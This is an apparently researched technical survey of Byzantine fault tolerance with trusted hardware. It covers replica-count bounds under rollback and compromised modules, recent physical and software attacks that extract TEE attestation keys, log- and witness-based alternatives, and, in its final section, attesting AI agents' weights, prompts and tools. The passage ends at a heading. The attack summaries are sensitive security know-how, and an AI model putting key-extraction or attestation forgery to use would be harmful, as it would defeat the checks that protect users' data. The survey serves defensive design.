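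Other tests added restarts. With seven replicas, three of which rejoined in every session, throughput fell by 13% and latency rose from 29 to 34 milliseconds. With 41 replicas, 20 of which rejoined in every session, throughput fell by 69% and latency tripled to 1.9 seconds. The versions with ROTE and Achilles slowed much more sharply in the seven-replica test because they had to wait for timeouts whenever a leader crashed. None of the restart tests included a Byzantine replica (f was zero), so they show how much rejoining slows the protocol, not how it performs under a rollback or cloning attack.

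### When the number returns to 3f+1

Keshavarzi and colleagues asked how many replicas a group needs if it has no rollback-proof counter at all. They studied a simpler task than ordering requests, in which replicas store a value that clients can read and overwrite. Each replica runs its whole program inside a TEE, so it follows the protocol as long as it is running. It may crash, restart, or restart from an old file. The bound depends on three numbers:

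- k is the largest number of faulty replicas. These crash for good, keep crashing forever, or roll back at least once.
- r is the largest number of faulty replicas that roll back.
- b is the largest number of correct replicas that restart at least once. These never roll back and eventually stay up.

Messages may take any amount of time. The task is possible exactly when

n ≥ 2k + min(b, r) + 1.

For k = 3, this gives:

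| Replicas that may roll back (r) | Correct replicas that may restart (b) | Replicas needed (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any number | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 or more | 10 |

The number of replicas needed returns to 3k+1 when every faulty replica may roll back and at least k correct replicas may restart. The second condition matters because a correct replica that has restarted looks the same as one that has rolled back.

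To see why, suppose there are three replicas, P, Q and R, and k, r and b are all 1. A client writes a new value, which reaches Q and R while the network delays the messages to P. The write has to finish without P, because P may have crashed. R then restarts from an old file and loses the new value. When a second client tries to read it, the network delays Q's messages, and P and R both report the old value. The reader must accept the old value, because Q may have crashed for good and R may be a correct replica that restarted before anyone wrote anything. If correct replicas never restarted, the reader could ignore R and wait for Q.

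A service that orders requests can also store a value, so under the same assumptions it needs at least as many replicas as storage does. In a service that runs for years, nearly every machine will restart, which makes b large. The TEEs then no longer reduce the number of replicas, unless something limits r or the timing of restarts. They still speed up reads, which take four message delays instead of the eight that Byzantine storage can require.

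RR, the 2023 model by Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues, sets separate limits on the number of rollbacks and the number of replicas unavailable at once. If both limits are two, the group needs five replicas. A write needs confirmation from three of them. A read needs three replies, plus one more for each reply from a replica that has restarted and not yet confirmed its state, up to five in total.

Keshavarzi and colleagues found that RR's storage protocol can still lose a completed write. Call the five replicas P1 to P5:

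1. P1 starts to replace the value 0 with 1. P2 stores the 1 and confirms it.
2. P2 restarts from an old file that contains 0. It asks P3, P4 and P5 for the current value. None of them has received the 1 yet, so P2 concludes that its 0 is current.
3. P1 stores the 1 on itself and on P3. It still counts P2's earlier confirmation, which makes three, and reports success.
4. A reader asks P2, P4 and P5, and all three answer 0.

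Keshavarzi and colleagues' protocol, TEE-Rex, prevents this by giving each replica a number that rises with every restart. When P2 asks P3 for the current value, P3 records P2's new number and includes it when later confirming P1's write. P1 can then see that P2 has restarted and discards P2's earlier confirmation. The replicas store these numbers in each other's memory and need neither saved files nor hardware counters.

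With TEE-Rex, 2d+2 replicas are enough even if any number of them roll back, provided that any two crashes are more than 12 message delays apart. Here d is the number of replicas that may never recover permanently, so d = 3 requires eight replicas instead of ten. If crashes are closer together, reads and writes may stall, but clients never get a wrong value.

Pallas also depends on limiting restarts, specifically how many modules are down at once. It uses fewer than 3f+1 replicas only if u is less than half of f. Its emergency procedure requires u to be at least f, so a group with this protection always needs more than 3f+1 replicas.

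## What if the trusted modules are compromised?

In a rollback or cloning attack, a faulty host misuses a module that still works as designed. An attacker who extracts the module's signing key no longer needs the module and can forge certificates for any message with any counter value.

Suppose seven replicas with quorums of four run a protocol such as MinBFT. They tolerate three faults as long as every module is sound. In this case only the leader, L, is faulty, but it has its module's key. The network delays all messages between two halves of the honest replicas, with three in each half:

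1. L certifies request x as number 1 and sends it to the first half. These three replicas and L make a quorum of four, so the three execute x.
2. L certifies request y as number 1 too and sends it to the second half. These three also reach four votes with L's and execute y.
3. L replies to both clients, so each gets the four matching replies it needs.

A single lying replica, L, has split a group that was supposed to tolerate three. Without modules, the same seven machines could run PBFT with quorums of five and tolerate two faults. L and half of the honest replicas would then have only four votes, one short of a quorum. Two liars could not split the group either, because they would need six honest replicas, three for each side, and only five would be left.

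### Counting the broken modules

Let k be the largest number of faulty replicas whose modules may be broken too. By the earlier counting argument about overlapping quorums, a group needs 2f + t + 1 replicas if t of the faulty ones can vote both ways. Here those are the k replicas with broken modules, so (as a matter of arithmetic, not a result from a published protocol)

n ≥ 2f + k + 1.

With one replica fewer, the attack on the group of seven works in general: k liars stand between two groups of f honest replicas that cannot hear each other. For f = 3, the formula gives:

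| Faulty replicas with broken modules (k) | Replicas needed (n) | Quorum | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

When k = f, the group needs 3f+1 replicas, as if it had no modules. Replicas can detect that another replica has no module, but they can't distinguish a compromised module from a sound one. Raftel, for example, would still count votes from a replica with a compromised module towards a TEE quorum.

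The formula also assumes that an attacker who extracts one module's key can forge only that module's certificates. This is not true of modules that use MACs, because they all share one secret key. An attacker who extracts it from any of them can forge certificates in the name of every replica, including the honest ones. MinBFT's fastest certificates use MACs, so they are the riskiest if the hardware may be compromised. Extra replicas don't help against this kind of forgery unless the replicas also authenticate each other's messages in some other way.

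### Why many modules may break at once

The seven replicas may well all use the same chip and firmware, which exposes them to a common-mode failure, where one cause makes many supposedly independent components fail together. Such a failure can take k from zero straight to f. If modules broke independently, planning for k = 1 might be enough, because with a 1% chance for each, the chance that three particular modules were all broken would be one in a million.

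For example, Google researchers told AMD about a flaw that could remove the protection of SEV, AMD's technology for isolating whole virtual machines. Operators had to update every affected platform to stop attackers from loading malicious microcode (the processor's lowest level of software). Until they did, every replica on an affected platform had the same weakness.

Signing keys are another shared part. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) found that attestation for both SGX and TDX, Intel's similar technology for virtual machines, depends on a single Intel-signed enclave in each machine. This enclave holds a key for certifying other keys. They extracted the key from a machine that had Intel's highest trust status and could then sign false attestation reports for programs that ran without protection.

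If a group admits modules based only on attestation, an attacker who extracts one module's key can pass off any number of imitations as genuine. A group that records the keys of particular modules during setup, as in Chun and colleagues' design, is less exposed because the attacker would have to extract a key from each of those modules.

### Hacked machines and dishonest operators

Chun and colleagues distinguish two reasons a machine might misbehave. In their faulty application model, the owner is honest but an outsider has taken over the software. In their faulty operator model, the owner makes the machine misbehave. They point out that Byzantine protocols work the same way in both cases, but designers need to know which case they are in because they must explain why no more than f replicas will be faulty.

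A bank that owns all its replicas and keeps them in guarded rooms is in the first situation. It worries about worms and viruses, and it can set up the trusted modules itself. An attack that requires opening the server matters only if an employee or visiting technician might carry it out.

Now suppose that seven companies each host one replica because they do not trust each other. The replicas have to trust the module's manufacturer, since each module is supposed to restrain the company that owns the server. That company can open the server whenever it likes. If three of the seven companies are dishonest, all three can attack their modules, so k equals f from the start. Whether 2f+1 replicas are enough for this group depends on how hard it is to break a module with physical access to it.

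### Attacks on server hardware

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that do this cheaply. All of them use a small device between the processor and its memory.

KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. It works on both Intel and AMD servers and uses a device that costs less than 50 euros. The researchers warn that maintenance staff or a government could use it without leaving a trace. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University that extracted an SGX attestation key. Members of the same team then extended that attack to DDR5, a newer type of memory, and named the new version TEE.fail.

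| Attack | Published | Products | What the researchers obtained | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory, including writing to it on SGX | Under €50 |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | An attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory | An Intel attestation key, and a signing key from a protected AMD virtual machine | Under $1,000 |

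Earlier work estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues write that a hobbyist can build their version from second-hand parts. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of a blockchain company that uses TEEs, reports that the WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes and the TEE.fail attack about 15.

Both teams from Georgia Tech and Purdue tried their keys on working systems. According to the post, the WireTap team joined the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its data confidential, and received a secret that its nodes share. The TEE.fail team showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for Ethereum, could read confidential settings and trade ahead of users without detection. The team also ran unprotected programs on a graphics processor while presenting an NVIDIA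 attestation from a different computer.

For a replica group, the keys stolen from running programs matter most. Chuang and colleagues took a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran in an AMD virtual machine. They also took a key-exchange key from an enclave on the Secret network, which let them obtain the network's master key. A trusted counter that signs its certificates on the same hardware would also have a signing key that could be stolen.

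The manufacturers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. In response to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel said that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand attackers with physical access, and that it did not plan to list either attack in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommends an optional integrity mode on its newer server processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists those same processors among the ones that TEE.fail affects and repeats that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in its current processors.

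AMD likewise announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) or in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a reply to a report by members of the Battering RAM team and others. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD calls a physical attack on its built-in security processor out of scope too, but lists updates from December 2025 that defend against it.

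Firmware defences may not last, however. AMD and Intel responded to BadRAM, a 2024 attack, with software fixes. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on BadRAM and Battering RAM, states that about $50 of custom hardware defeats the firmware defences against BadRAM.

Some attacks need no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which uses only software to give a malicious host full access to virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time and could also forge attestation reports. Another attack, StackWarp, interferes with programs inside such machines without decrypting their memory, and its discoverers say it can expose keys and passwords. AMD rated that flaw low severity, according to SecurityWeek.

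The two kinds of attack affect k differently. Manufacturers can often fix a software flaw, but until they do, it affects every machine of the same type. An intruder with enough control over the host may be able to exploit it remotely, so it is relevant to the bank as well. An attacker has to repeat a physical attack on a counter's own key for each machine, but the manufacturer may be unable to fix the weakness in chips it has already sold.

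Breaking a module costs so little that any of the seven companies could afford to do it to a replica in its own building. A group that wants to tolerate three dishonest companies should therefore plan for ten replicas. Modules on current server processors could justify a smaller group only if the companies kept their machines where none of them could tamper with the hardware.

### Would different modules fail separately?

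A group could buy its modules from different manufacturers so that one flaw does not affect all of them, but *DuoBFT* notes that relying on TEEs leaves few kinds of hardware to choose from.

Using different module designs also saves no machines unless there are at least four designs. Suppose a flaw breaks every module of one design, and only one design is broken at a time. An attacker will then try to corrupt the replicas that use the broken design. If 3f replicas are divided among two or three designs, at least one design has f or more replicas, so k can still reach f and the group needs 3f+1.

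Savings start at four designs, and only in larger groups. For f = 10, 28 replicas are enough if each of four designs has seven of them, compared with 31 without modules. For f = 3, reducing the number from ten to nine takes five designs, because no more than two replicas may share one. (These figures also follow from n ≥ 2f + k + 1.)

This assumes that separate designs have separate flaws. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption about software in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without working together, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. Independent failures would have produced far fewer such overlaps. Some of the programmers had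 made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

Variety still helped in the experiment. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on the same input, whereas 27 copies of a single faulty program would all have failed together. But the results show that a designer cannot simply multiply small probabilities, as in the one-in-a-million estimate above. Student programs are very different from processors, but an attacker also searches for inputs that cause failures instead of picking them at random.

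The attacks on TEEs show a similar pattern. Battering RAM and TEE.fail both worked on Intel and AMD hardware, so mixing modules from the two companies would not have protected a group. Chuang and colleagues trace the problem to a design choice that server TEEs share, deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory, and the change to deterministic encryption raised the limit to 1 TB. Fabricked and the microcode flaw, by contrast, affected AMD's technology, so a mix of manufacturers would have limited the damage.

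Remote attestation can make it harder to run different software on each replica. The simplest check is to require that every replica's code has the same hash, so all the replicas have the same bugs. Castro and Liskov recommended a different implementation on each machine. A group can combine attestation with varied software by approving several hashes, but then it has to examine several programs.

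### Protocols that expect modules to fail

Some designs keep 3f+1 replicas and use trusted hardware for other purposes. DuoBFT lets each client choose how much to rely on the modules. With seven replicas and f = 2, a client that trusts the modules can accept a decision after three votes, while a more cautious client waits for five.

*DuoBFT* shows that fast decisions can be made with three votes out of seven, even though two sets of three may not overlap, as long as the leader's module never gives two requests the same number and any new leader consults a larger quorum of five. If the leader's module is compromised, the leader can get two honest replicas to vote for x and two others for y, and clients that trust the modules may accept conflicting results. Clients that wait for five votes are not affected, because any two sets of five share at least three replicas, and at most two of these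 are faulty. In tests over long distances, a version that ran several instances in parallel made the fast decisions with 30% lower latency than existing protocols.

SplitBFT limits how much damage one broken enclave can do. *Resilient Byzantine Fault-Tolerance Using Multiple Trusted Execution Environments*, a master's thesis by Becker, describes how it divides each PBFT replica into three enclaves, which prepare, confirm and execute requests. The enclaves do not trust each other, even on the same machine. The service keeps its data correct as long as no more than f enclaves of each type are faulty. With four replicas, an attacker could control the preparation enclave on the first, the confirmation enclave on the second and the execution enclave on the third without corrupting the data. In PBFT, this would mean three faulty replicas, and a group of four can tolerate only one.

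SplitBFT helps most against software bugs that affect one type of enclave on a few machines. If a bug affects all the preparation enclaves, more than f of them are faulty, unless the machines use different implementations. Becker's modular design makes it easier to write different implementations, even in different programming languages. Breaking a processor exposes all three enclaves on a machine, so SplitBFT tolerates no more physically compromised machines than PBFT does. It is also unlikely to improve availability, because a host can always refuse to run its enclaves.

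### Replacing replicas before they accumulate faults

A service that runs for years may suffer more than f intrusions, even if they happen one at a time. *TEE-Assisted Recovery and Upgrades for Long-Running BFT Services* (Messadi, Gerber and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack on the Ronin blockchain network in which the intruders went unnoticed for over a week and caused a loss of $615 million. The paper's system, Naboris, therefore replaces each replica at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects an intrusion.

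Each replica runs in a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, and the group maintains a shared recovery counter. When at least f+1 replicas report that their timers have run out, the group raises the counter, and the new value determines which replica to replace next. The others exclude that replica until its host has started a fresh virtual machine with the latest security updates and new keys. The host gives the new machine the counter value at startup, after which nobody can change it. The hardware includes this value in every attestation report, so the old virtual machine cannot pretend to be its replacement.

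The replicas also have to agree on the hash of each new software version before they accept it. This prevents an attacker from keeping a vulnerable version in use by blocking the update.

Naboris assumes that an attacker may find a bug in the code inside the TEE. Messadi and colleagues therefore rule out Hybster and Damysus, which require that code to work correctly, and run PBFT with 3f+1 replicas. In a group of four, renewing one replica leaves only the three that a quorum needs, so the service has to wait if another replica doesn't respond during the renewal.

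Naboris does not protect against attacks on the TEE itself, and its proof of renewal depends on genuine attestation reports. An attacker who could forge these reports, as Fabricked did, might claim to have renewed a replica while the old one kept running. Renewal also cannot repair a weakness in the processor, because the new virtual machine runs on the same processor.

The Internet Computer, a blockchain that runs programs on independently operated machines, is gradually moving its nodes into TEEs. Internet Computer's *Trusted Execution Environments* describes this as extra protection for the nodes' data and software, not as a way to use fewer nodes. Only some nodes have a TEE during the changeover. By the formula in *Breaking Fault Lines*, a group gains no fault tolerance until more than two-thirds of its members have one. If the network keeps its current choice of TEE, all the nodes will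 use one manufacturer's technology, SEV-SNP.

### Checking where the machine is

Manufacturers leave physical security to the machine's owner, so users need to know who that is. Attestation shows which code a processor has loaded, but not whether it is in a guarded data centre or in someone's basement. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have started to check where machines are located, or to accept only processors on an approved list. Intel suggests that owners identify their machines by the certificates the machines present during attestation.

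Cloud providers differ in whether their attestations show that a machine is in their cloud. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an attestation from Microsoft's Azure identified the machine as part of Azure, while one from an ordinary Google virtual machine with TDX looked the same as one from a private server running Google's firmware. Google was reportedly working on this.

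An approved list is practical for a group of seven replicas because its members are known in advance. It also lets the seven companies plan with a smaller k again, if each keeps its replica in a data centre where the company has no access to the hardware. They would then depend on the people who guard the building. If all seven chose the same cloud provider, a dishonest technician there could reach every module.

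## Can software prevent equivocation without trusted hardware?

Since attackers can break trusted modules so cheaply, it would help if replicas could stop each other from equivocating just by exchanging messages. Bracha published a protocol for this in the 1980s, but it needs 3f+1 replicas itself. Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) describes how it works when a replica L has a message for the others:

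1. L sends its message to everyone.
2. Each replica echoes the first message it receives from L to everyone, and never echoes a second one.
3. A replica that receives n − f matching echoes sends everyone a vote for that message. It also votes if it receives f+1 matching votes.
4. A replica delivers the message once it has n − f matching votes.

Suppose there are four replicas and the faulty one, L, sends x to A and B but y to C. Then y can get at most two echoes, from C and L, so no correct replica votes for it. If L echoes x, then x can get three echoes. A replica that delivers x has three votes, at least two of them from correct replicas, which is enough to make every other correct replica vote for x. If L stays silent after its first messages, no correct replica delivers either message.

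With three replicas, two echoes would have to be enough, and the split-brain attack would work again.

Bracha and Toueg proved in 1985 that no asynchronous protocol can do better than 3f+1, and signatures alone do not change that.

In a group of 3f+1 members, the broadcast prevents equivocation much as a module does. Bracha's *Asynchronous byzantine agreement protocols* used it to filter messages so that Byzantine replicas appeared to fail only by stopping, then ran a protocol designed for such failures on top. With fewer replicas, software needs some other assumption to replace the trusted hardware.

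### Messages that arrive on time

Dolev and Strong's 1983 protocol assumes that replicas sign their messages and that every message arrives within a known time. The replicas work in rounds long enough for all messages to arrive. L signs its message and sends it in round 1, and the others forward it in later rounds. If L has signed both x and y, all the replicas find out and choose a default, such as leaving the slot empty.

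With f = 1, two rounds seem to be enough if replicas check how many replicas have signed each message. Without this check, L could send nothing in round 1 and then send x to A alone in round 2. A would accept x, with no time left to forward it to B. Decentralized Thoughts' *Dolev-Strong* (2019) explains that the protocol prevents this by having a replica accept a message in round k only if k different replicas have signed it, starting with L. A therefore rejects x in round 2, because only L has signed it.

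In general, the protocol takes f+1 rounds. A message that a replica accepts in the last round has f+1 signatures, so at least one correct replica has signed it and already forwarded it to everyone. Lamport and colleagues had proposed a very similar protocol in 1982 but, according to Decentralized Thoughts, do not seem to have said that replicas must reject messages that arrive late with too few signatures.

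L can still equivocate in this protocol, but the others learn of it before they decide. This depends on both known delays and keys set up in advance. *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement* (Katz, 2021) states that without such keys, known delays alone leave the minimum at 3f+1 replicas.

The broadcast tolerates any number of faulty replicas, but a replicated service built on it still needs 2f+1 replicas, the same number as with trusted modules. A client that was offline during the rounds cannot check when a message arrived, and the replicas cannot prove it afterwards, so the client has to rely on what most replicas report.

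However, the protocol is slow. Dolev and Strong proved that agreement requires at least f+1 rounds, no matter what messages the replicas exchange. If f = 3 and the designers allow one second for a message to arrive, each broadcast takes four seconds, even if messages usually arrive within a millisecond. A shorter limit is riskier. If L sends x to A and y to B in round 1, and the messages between A and B arrive after the end of round 2, A decides x and B decides y. In MinBFT, late messages could delay requests but not produce conflicting decisions.

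### A channel that three replicas share

Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, point out that equivocation always involves three replicas, because a faulty one must send different messages to two correct ones. A channel that always delivers the same message to all three would prevent this. Fitzi and Maurer showed in 2000 that giving every set of three replicas such a channel lowers the minimum number of replicas from 3f+1 to 2f+1 in a system with known delays but no signatures.

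Considine, Fitzi and colleagues (2005), in *Byzantine Agreement Given Partial Broadcast*, extended this to channels shared by b parties. If h of the n parties are honest, broadcast to the whole group is possible exactly when

2n/h < b + 1.

With h = n − f, this is the same as n > f(b+1)/(b−1). For f = 10, it gives:

| Parties on each channel (b) | Condition | Parties needed for f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
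| 2 (ordinary links) | n > 3f | 31 |
| 3 | n > 2f | 21 |
| 4 | n > 5f/3 | 17 |
| 5 | n > 3f/2 | 16 |

A replicated service gains nothing from channels with more than three parties, because its clients need a correct majority anyway.

A small example shows why three-party channels require an honest majority. Suppose that every three of L, A, B and C share a channel, and that L and one other are liars. L sends x on its channel with A and B, and y on its channel with B and C, so B knows L is lying. B cannot hear L's channel with A and C. A claims L sent x there, and C claims L sent y, so B cannot tell which of them is lying.

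If A is correct, it has heard only x from L. It cannot rule out that L is honest and B and C are lying, so it must accept x. If C is correct, it must accept y for the same reason. B must agree with whichever of them is correct, but it can only guess which one that is. Considine, Levin and Metcalf, in *Byzantine Agreement with Faulty Majority using Bounded Broadcast*, prove the general case by arranging the parties in a ring in which neighbours are left in B's position.

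In 2012, Jaffe and colleagues showed how to use these channels without known delays. In PBFT, any two quorums must share a correct replica. If they share only a faulty replica, a channel connecting it to a correct replica in each quorum has the same effect, because the faulty replica cannot send those two replicas different messages.

Not every set of three replicas needs a channel. Seven replicas form 35 such sets, and by their formula the group can tolerate three faults even if any two of the sets lack a channel. If a third set also lacks one, the group may no longer tolerate three faults. Suppose two quorums of four share only one replica, the liar L. The first quorum also contains three correct replicas, and the second also contains one correct replica and two more liars. Only three sets contain L and a correct replica from each quorum. If all three lack a channel, L can tell the two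 quorums different things and split the group.

A shared wire or a radio link might provide such a channel between nearby machines. For ordinary networks, Jaffe and colleagues suggest multicast groups, shared cryptographic keys, or trusted logs and counters such as A2M and TrInc, which again require trusted hardware. They add that forcing a replica to use the channel may not always be possible, but that the two receivers can still prove afterwards that it lied.

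### Public logs

A transparency log is a public list that anyone can check for deleted or altered entries. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013. It records the certificates that identify websites, so a site's owner can notice if someone issues a false one.

The log is stored as a Merkle tree, in which each entry has a hash, each pair of hashes is hashed together, and so on up to a single root. For four entries a, b, c and d, the root is

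h( h(h(a) ‖ h(b)) ‖ h(h(c) ‖ h(d)) ).

The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This is the signed tree head, and it commits the operator to the whole list. Two kinds of short proof go with it:

- An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that c is the third entry, the operator supplies h(d) and the combined hash of a and b, and the reader recomputes the root. In a log with a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes.
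- A consistency proof shows that a newer log only adds entries to an older one. The root of the log with just a and b is h(h(a) ‖ h(b)). Given the combined hash of c and d, a reader can check that the new root contains the old one unchanged.

A replica L could keep such a log of its proposals, with the proposal for slot 9 at position 9. Its peers would accept a proposal only if it came with a signed tree head and an inclusion proof for the right position. This resembles A2M, except that L holds the signing key itself. L can therefore keep two logs, showing A one with x at position 9 and B another with y there, and the proofs from each log will be valid.

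A and B can discover this by gossip, which means sending each other the tree heads they have received. Two heads with the same number of entries but different roots, both signed by L, prove that L has equivocated. But the network may delay these messages until A and B have both acted, so gossip alone can't prevent equivocation, only detect it later.

### Damage before anyone notices

A server that shows clients two conflicting histories can do more harm before it is detected if it can move clients back and forth between them. SUNDR, a 2004 file system for untrusted servers, prevents this. It guarantees fork consistency, which means that once the server has hidden one user's operation from another, neither can ever see the other's later operations. The two users will discover the fork as soon as they compare what they have seen.

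*Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (Li and Mazières, 2007) presents BFT2F, which extends PBFT with a similar guarantee. BFT2F has 3f+1 replicas and behaves like PBFT when at most f are faulty. With f+1 to 2f faulty replicas, the system may stop, or the faulty replicas may split it into separate histories, but they cannot forge client requests.

Each replica keeps a running digest of the requests it has committed, much like the digest in an A2M log. A client accepts a result only if 2f+1 replicas return it with the same digest, and includes this digest in its next signed request. A replica ignores the request if the digest differs from the one it last sent that client. So a client that has accepted a result from one history cannot continue in the other.

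One request per client can still appear in both histories, because the client may sign it before seeing evidence of the fork. Li and Mazières call this slightly weaker guarantee fork* consistency. They prove that full fork consistency requires two rounds of messages between client and replicas for each request, and a client that crashes between rounds could block the service.

They give three examples with four replicas, two of them compromised:

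- **Door locks.** With PBFT, an attacker could open any door on a campus and leave no record. With BFT2F, a person whose access has been revoked might still get in for a while, but only through doors that their card used to open, and at least one correct replica records it.
- **A bank.** An attacker with $1,000 can withdraw it once in each history, for a total of $2,000. Under fork* consistency, he can also deposit $1,000 so that it counts in both histories, which raises his total to $3,000 after subtracting the deposit.
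- **Railway signals.** If each history covers only half of the trains, they may collide. A trusted client could raise a counter every few seconds, and trains that stopped seeing it rise would sound an alarm. Fork* consistency doubles the time this takes, because one increase may appear in both histories.

The modules in A2M-PBFT-E would prevent the second withdrawal, so the bank would lose nothing. BFT2F only limits what the attacker can do before the bank finds out.

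### Witnesses

Witnesses can stop a fork before anyone acts on it. A witness is an independent party that remembers the latest tree head it has signed for each log. It signs a new head only after checking a consistency proof from the old head. If replicas accept only tree heads that enough witnesses have signed, L cannot use its second log without getting the witnesses to sign conflicting heads.

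But witnesses can lie too. Suppose up to b of N witnesses may be Byzantine, and the log must keep working even if those b refuse to sign. It can then require at most N − b signatures. As with PBFT's quorums, any two sets of that size must share more than b witnesses, which gives

N ≥ 3b + 1.

Tolerating two dishonest witnesses takes seven witnesses in total, five of which must sign. Fewer are enough if the log is allowed to stop. If up to b witnesses may be dishonest, requiring signatures from all of b+1 witnesses lets one honest witness prevent a fork, but any witness can halt the log by going offline. Five witnesses with four required signatures prevent a fork even if two are dishonest, and the log keeps working if one is silent.

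The total number of machines may therefore not fall, but a witness needs much less computation and storage than a replica. It does not run the service, and it stores only one tree head per log instead of the service's data. One witness can also serve many unrelated groups. Sigsum, a log design for signed software, lets each verifier choose which witnesses to trust and how many of them must have signed.

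2f+1 replicas could use witnessed logs in place of trusted modules, since a tree head with enough signatures also serves as transferable proof between replicas. If L showed x to half of the witnesses and y to the rest, neither version would get enough signatures, and L could no longer use its log. The witnesses would also detect if L restarted from old state, because they store its latest tree head.

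The main drawback of a witnessed log is delay, because every certificate needs a round trip to the witnesses. With witnesses across Europe and a round trip of 35 milliseconds, MinBFT's two successive certificates would add about 70 milliseconds to each request. PBFT's prepare phase works similarly within the group, with the backups acting as witnesses to the leader's proposals.

### Borrowing a blockchain

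A public blockchain can serve as a channel that gives everyone the same messages. In 2017, Tomescu and Devadas built a log called Catena on Bitcoin. Each statement in the log is part of a transaction that spends an output of the previous statement's transaction. To put two conflicting statements at the same position, the operator would have to spend one output twice, and Bitcoin's network accepts only one of the two transactions.

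Clients need to download only the blockchain's block headers, which are 80 bytes each or about 12 kB a day, and a short proof for each statement. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and users commonly wait for six blocks, or about an hour, before they treat a transaction as final. That is far too slow for ordering individual requests, but a group could use the blockchain to publish an occasional checkpoint.

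Catena also depends on Bitcoin's assumptions. Honest miners must control most of the computing power. They must also receive each other's blocks in much less than the ten minutes between blocks, or they will extend different versions of the chain. Catena therefore doesn't require trust in the operator's hardware, but it again requires a known limit on message delays. Blockchains that run a protocol such as Tendermint stay safe without that limit, but they need at least 3f+1 validators to tolerate f Byzantine ones.

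## What can be attested about an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching files or making payments. The model generates text using billions of learned numbers, called weights. Remote attestation can easily identify a trusted counter because a single hash covers the whole program. An agent has many more parts, and some of them change with every request.

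Suppose a bank wants to use an agent that another company runs on a rented server. Before sending any customer data, the bank asks for evidence of what is running there. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) applies the standard roles in remote attestation to AI agents. The server is the attester, which produces the evidence. A verifier checks it, and the relying party, here the bank, acts on the result. The bank can verify the evidence itself or use a service. The AI company Cohere uses Intel's attestation service for its encrypted model hosting, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. When that hosting runs on Intel processors, Intel both makes the hardware and checks the evidence from it.

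### From the processor to the prompt

The evidence covers the agent's parts in turn: the graphics processor (GPU) that does most of the model's computation, the inference code that runs the model, and the system prompt that contains the operator's standing instructions.

| Part | Who signs | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | The processor, using a key that its manufacturer certified | The manufacturer's root certificate |
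| GPU | The GPU, using a key that NVIDIA certified | NVIDIA's root certificate and reference values |
| Firmware | The processor or a TPM | Values from the manufacturer or cloud provider |
| Operating system and inference code | The processor or a TPM | The hash of a version that the verifier has approved |
| Weights | The processor, after the inference code has hashed them | A hash from the model's developer or an auditor |
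| System prompt and tool list | The processor, after the agent's software has hashed them | The hash of the version that the operator approved |

The hardware measures only the software loaded at startup. Model weights are usually loaded later because they are so large, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that the same loading program may serve many different models. A hash of that program therefore doesn't identify the model.

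To identify the model, the program hashes the weights as they arrive and puts the hash in a field of the attestation report that is free for such data. The processor's signature then proves that the approved program supplied this hash. Someone still has to read the program's source code to check that it runs the weights it hashed. The bank also needs to know that the source matches the running program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source separately and checks that it gets the same file.

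The same field can hold a public key that the program has just created. If the bank encrypts its data with this key, only that program can read it, so the company cannot show a genuine report from one machine and then read the data on another.

The list of approved hashes also has to be up to date, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out. An old list might still approve software with a known flaw. None of the evidence helps against an attacker with a stolen attestation key, as in the TEE.fail attack.

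The prompt and the tools have received less attention than the weights. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a monitor that checks them when a request reaches its first agent, just before that agent's model runs. The monitor compares the model, the identity of each tool and a hash of the system prompt with the values recorded when the operator set up the agent, and it refuses the request if anything differs. So far this is only a simulation. The checks run in the same process as the agent, produce no signed report and don't measure the machine they run on.

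Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), connects an agent's parts to the hardware. The processor measures a small trusted monitor before the virtual machine starts. Omega then measures the models, their add-on weights and the agent's code in layers, so a new request requires hashing only what is new. Finally, it adds hashes of the user's input, the user's policy and the result, and a nonce from the user.

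### What confidential GPUs cost

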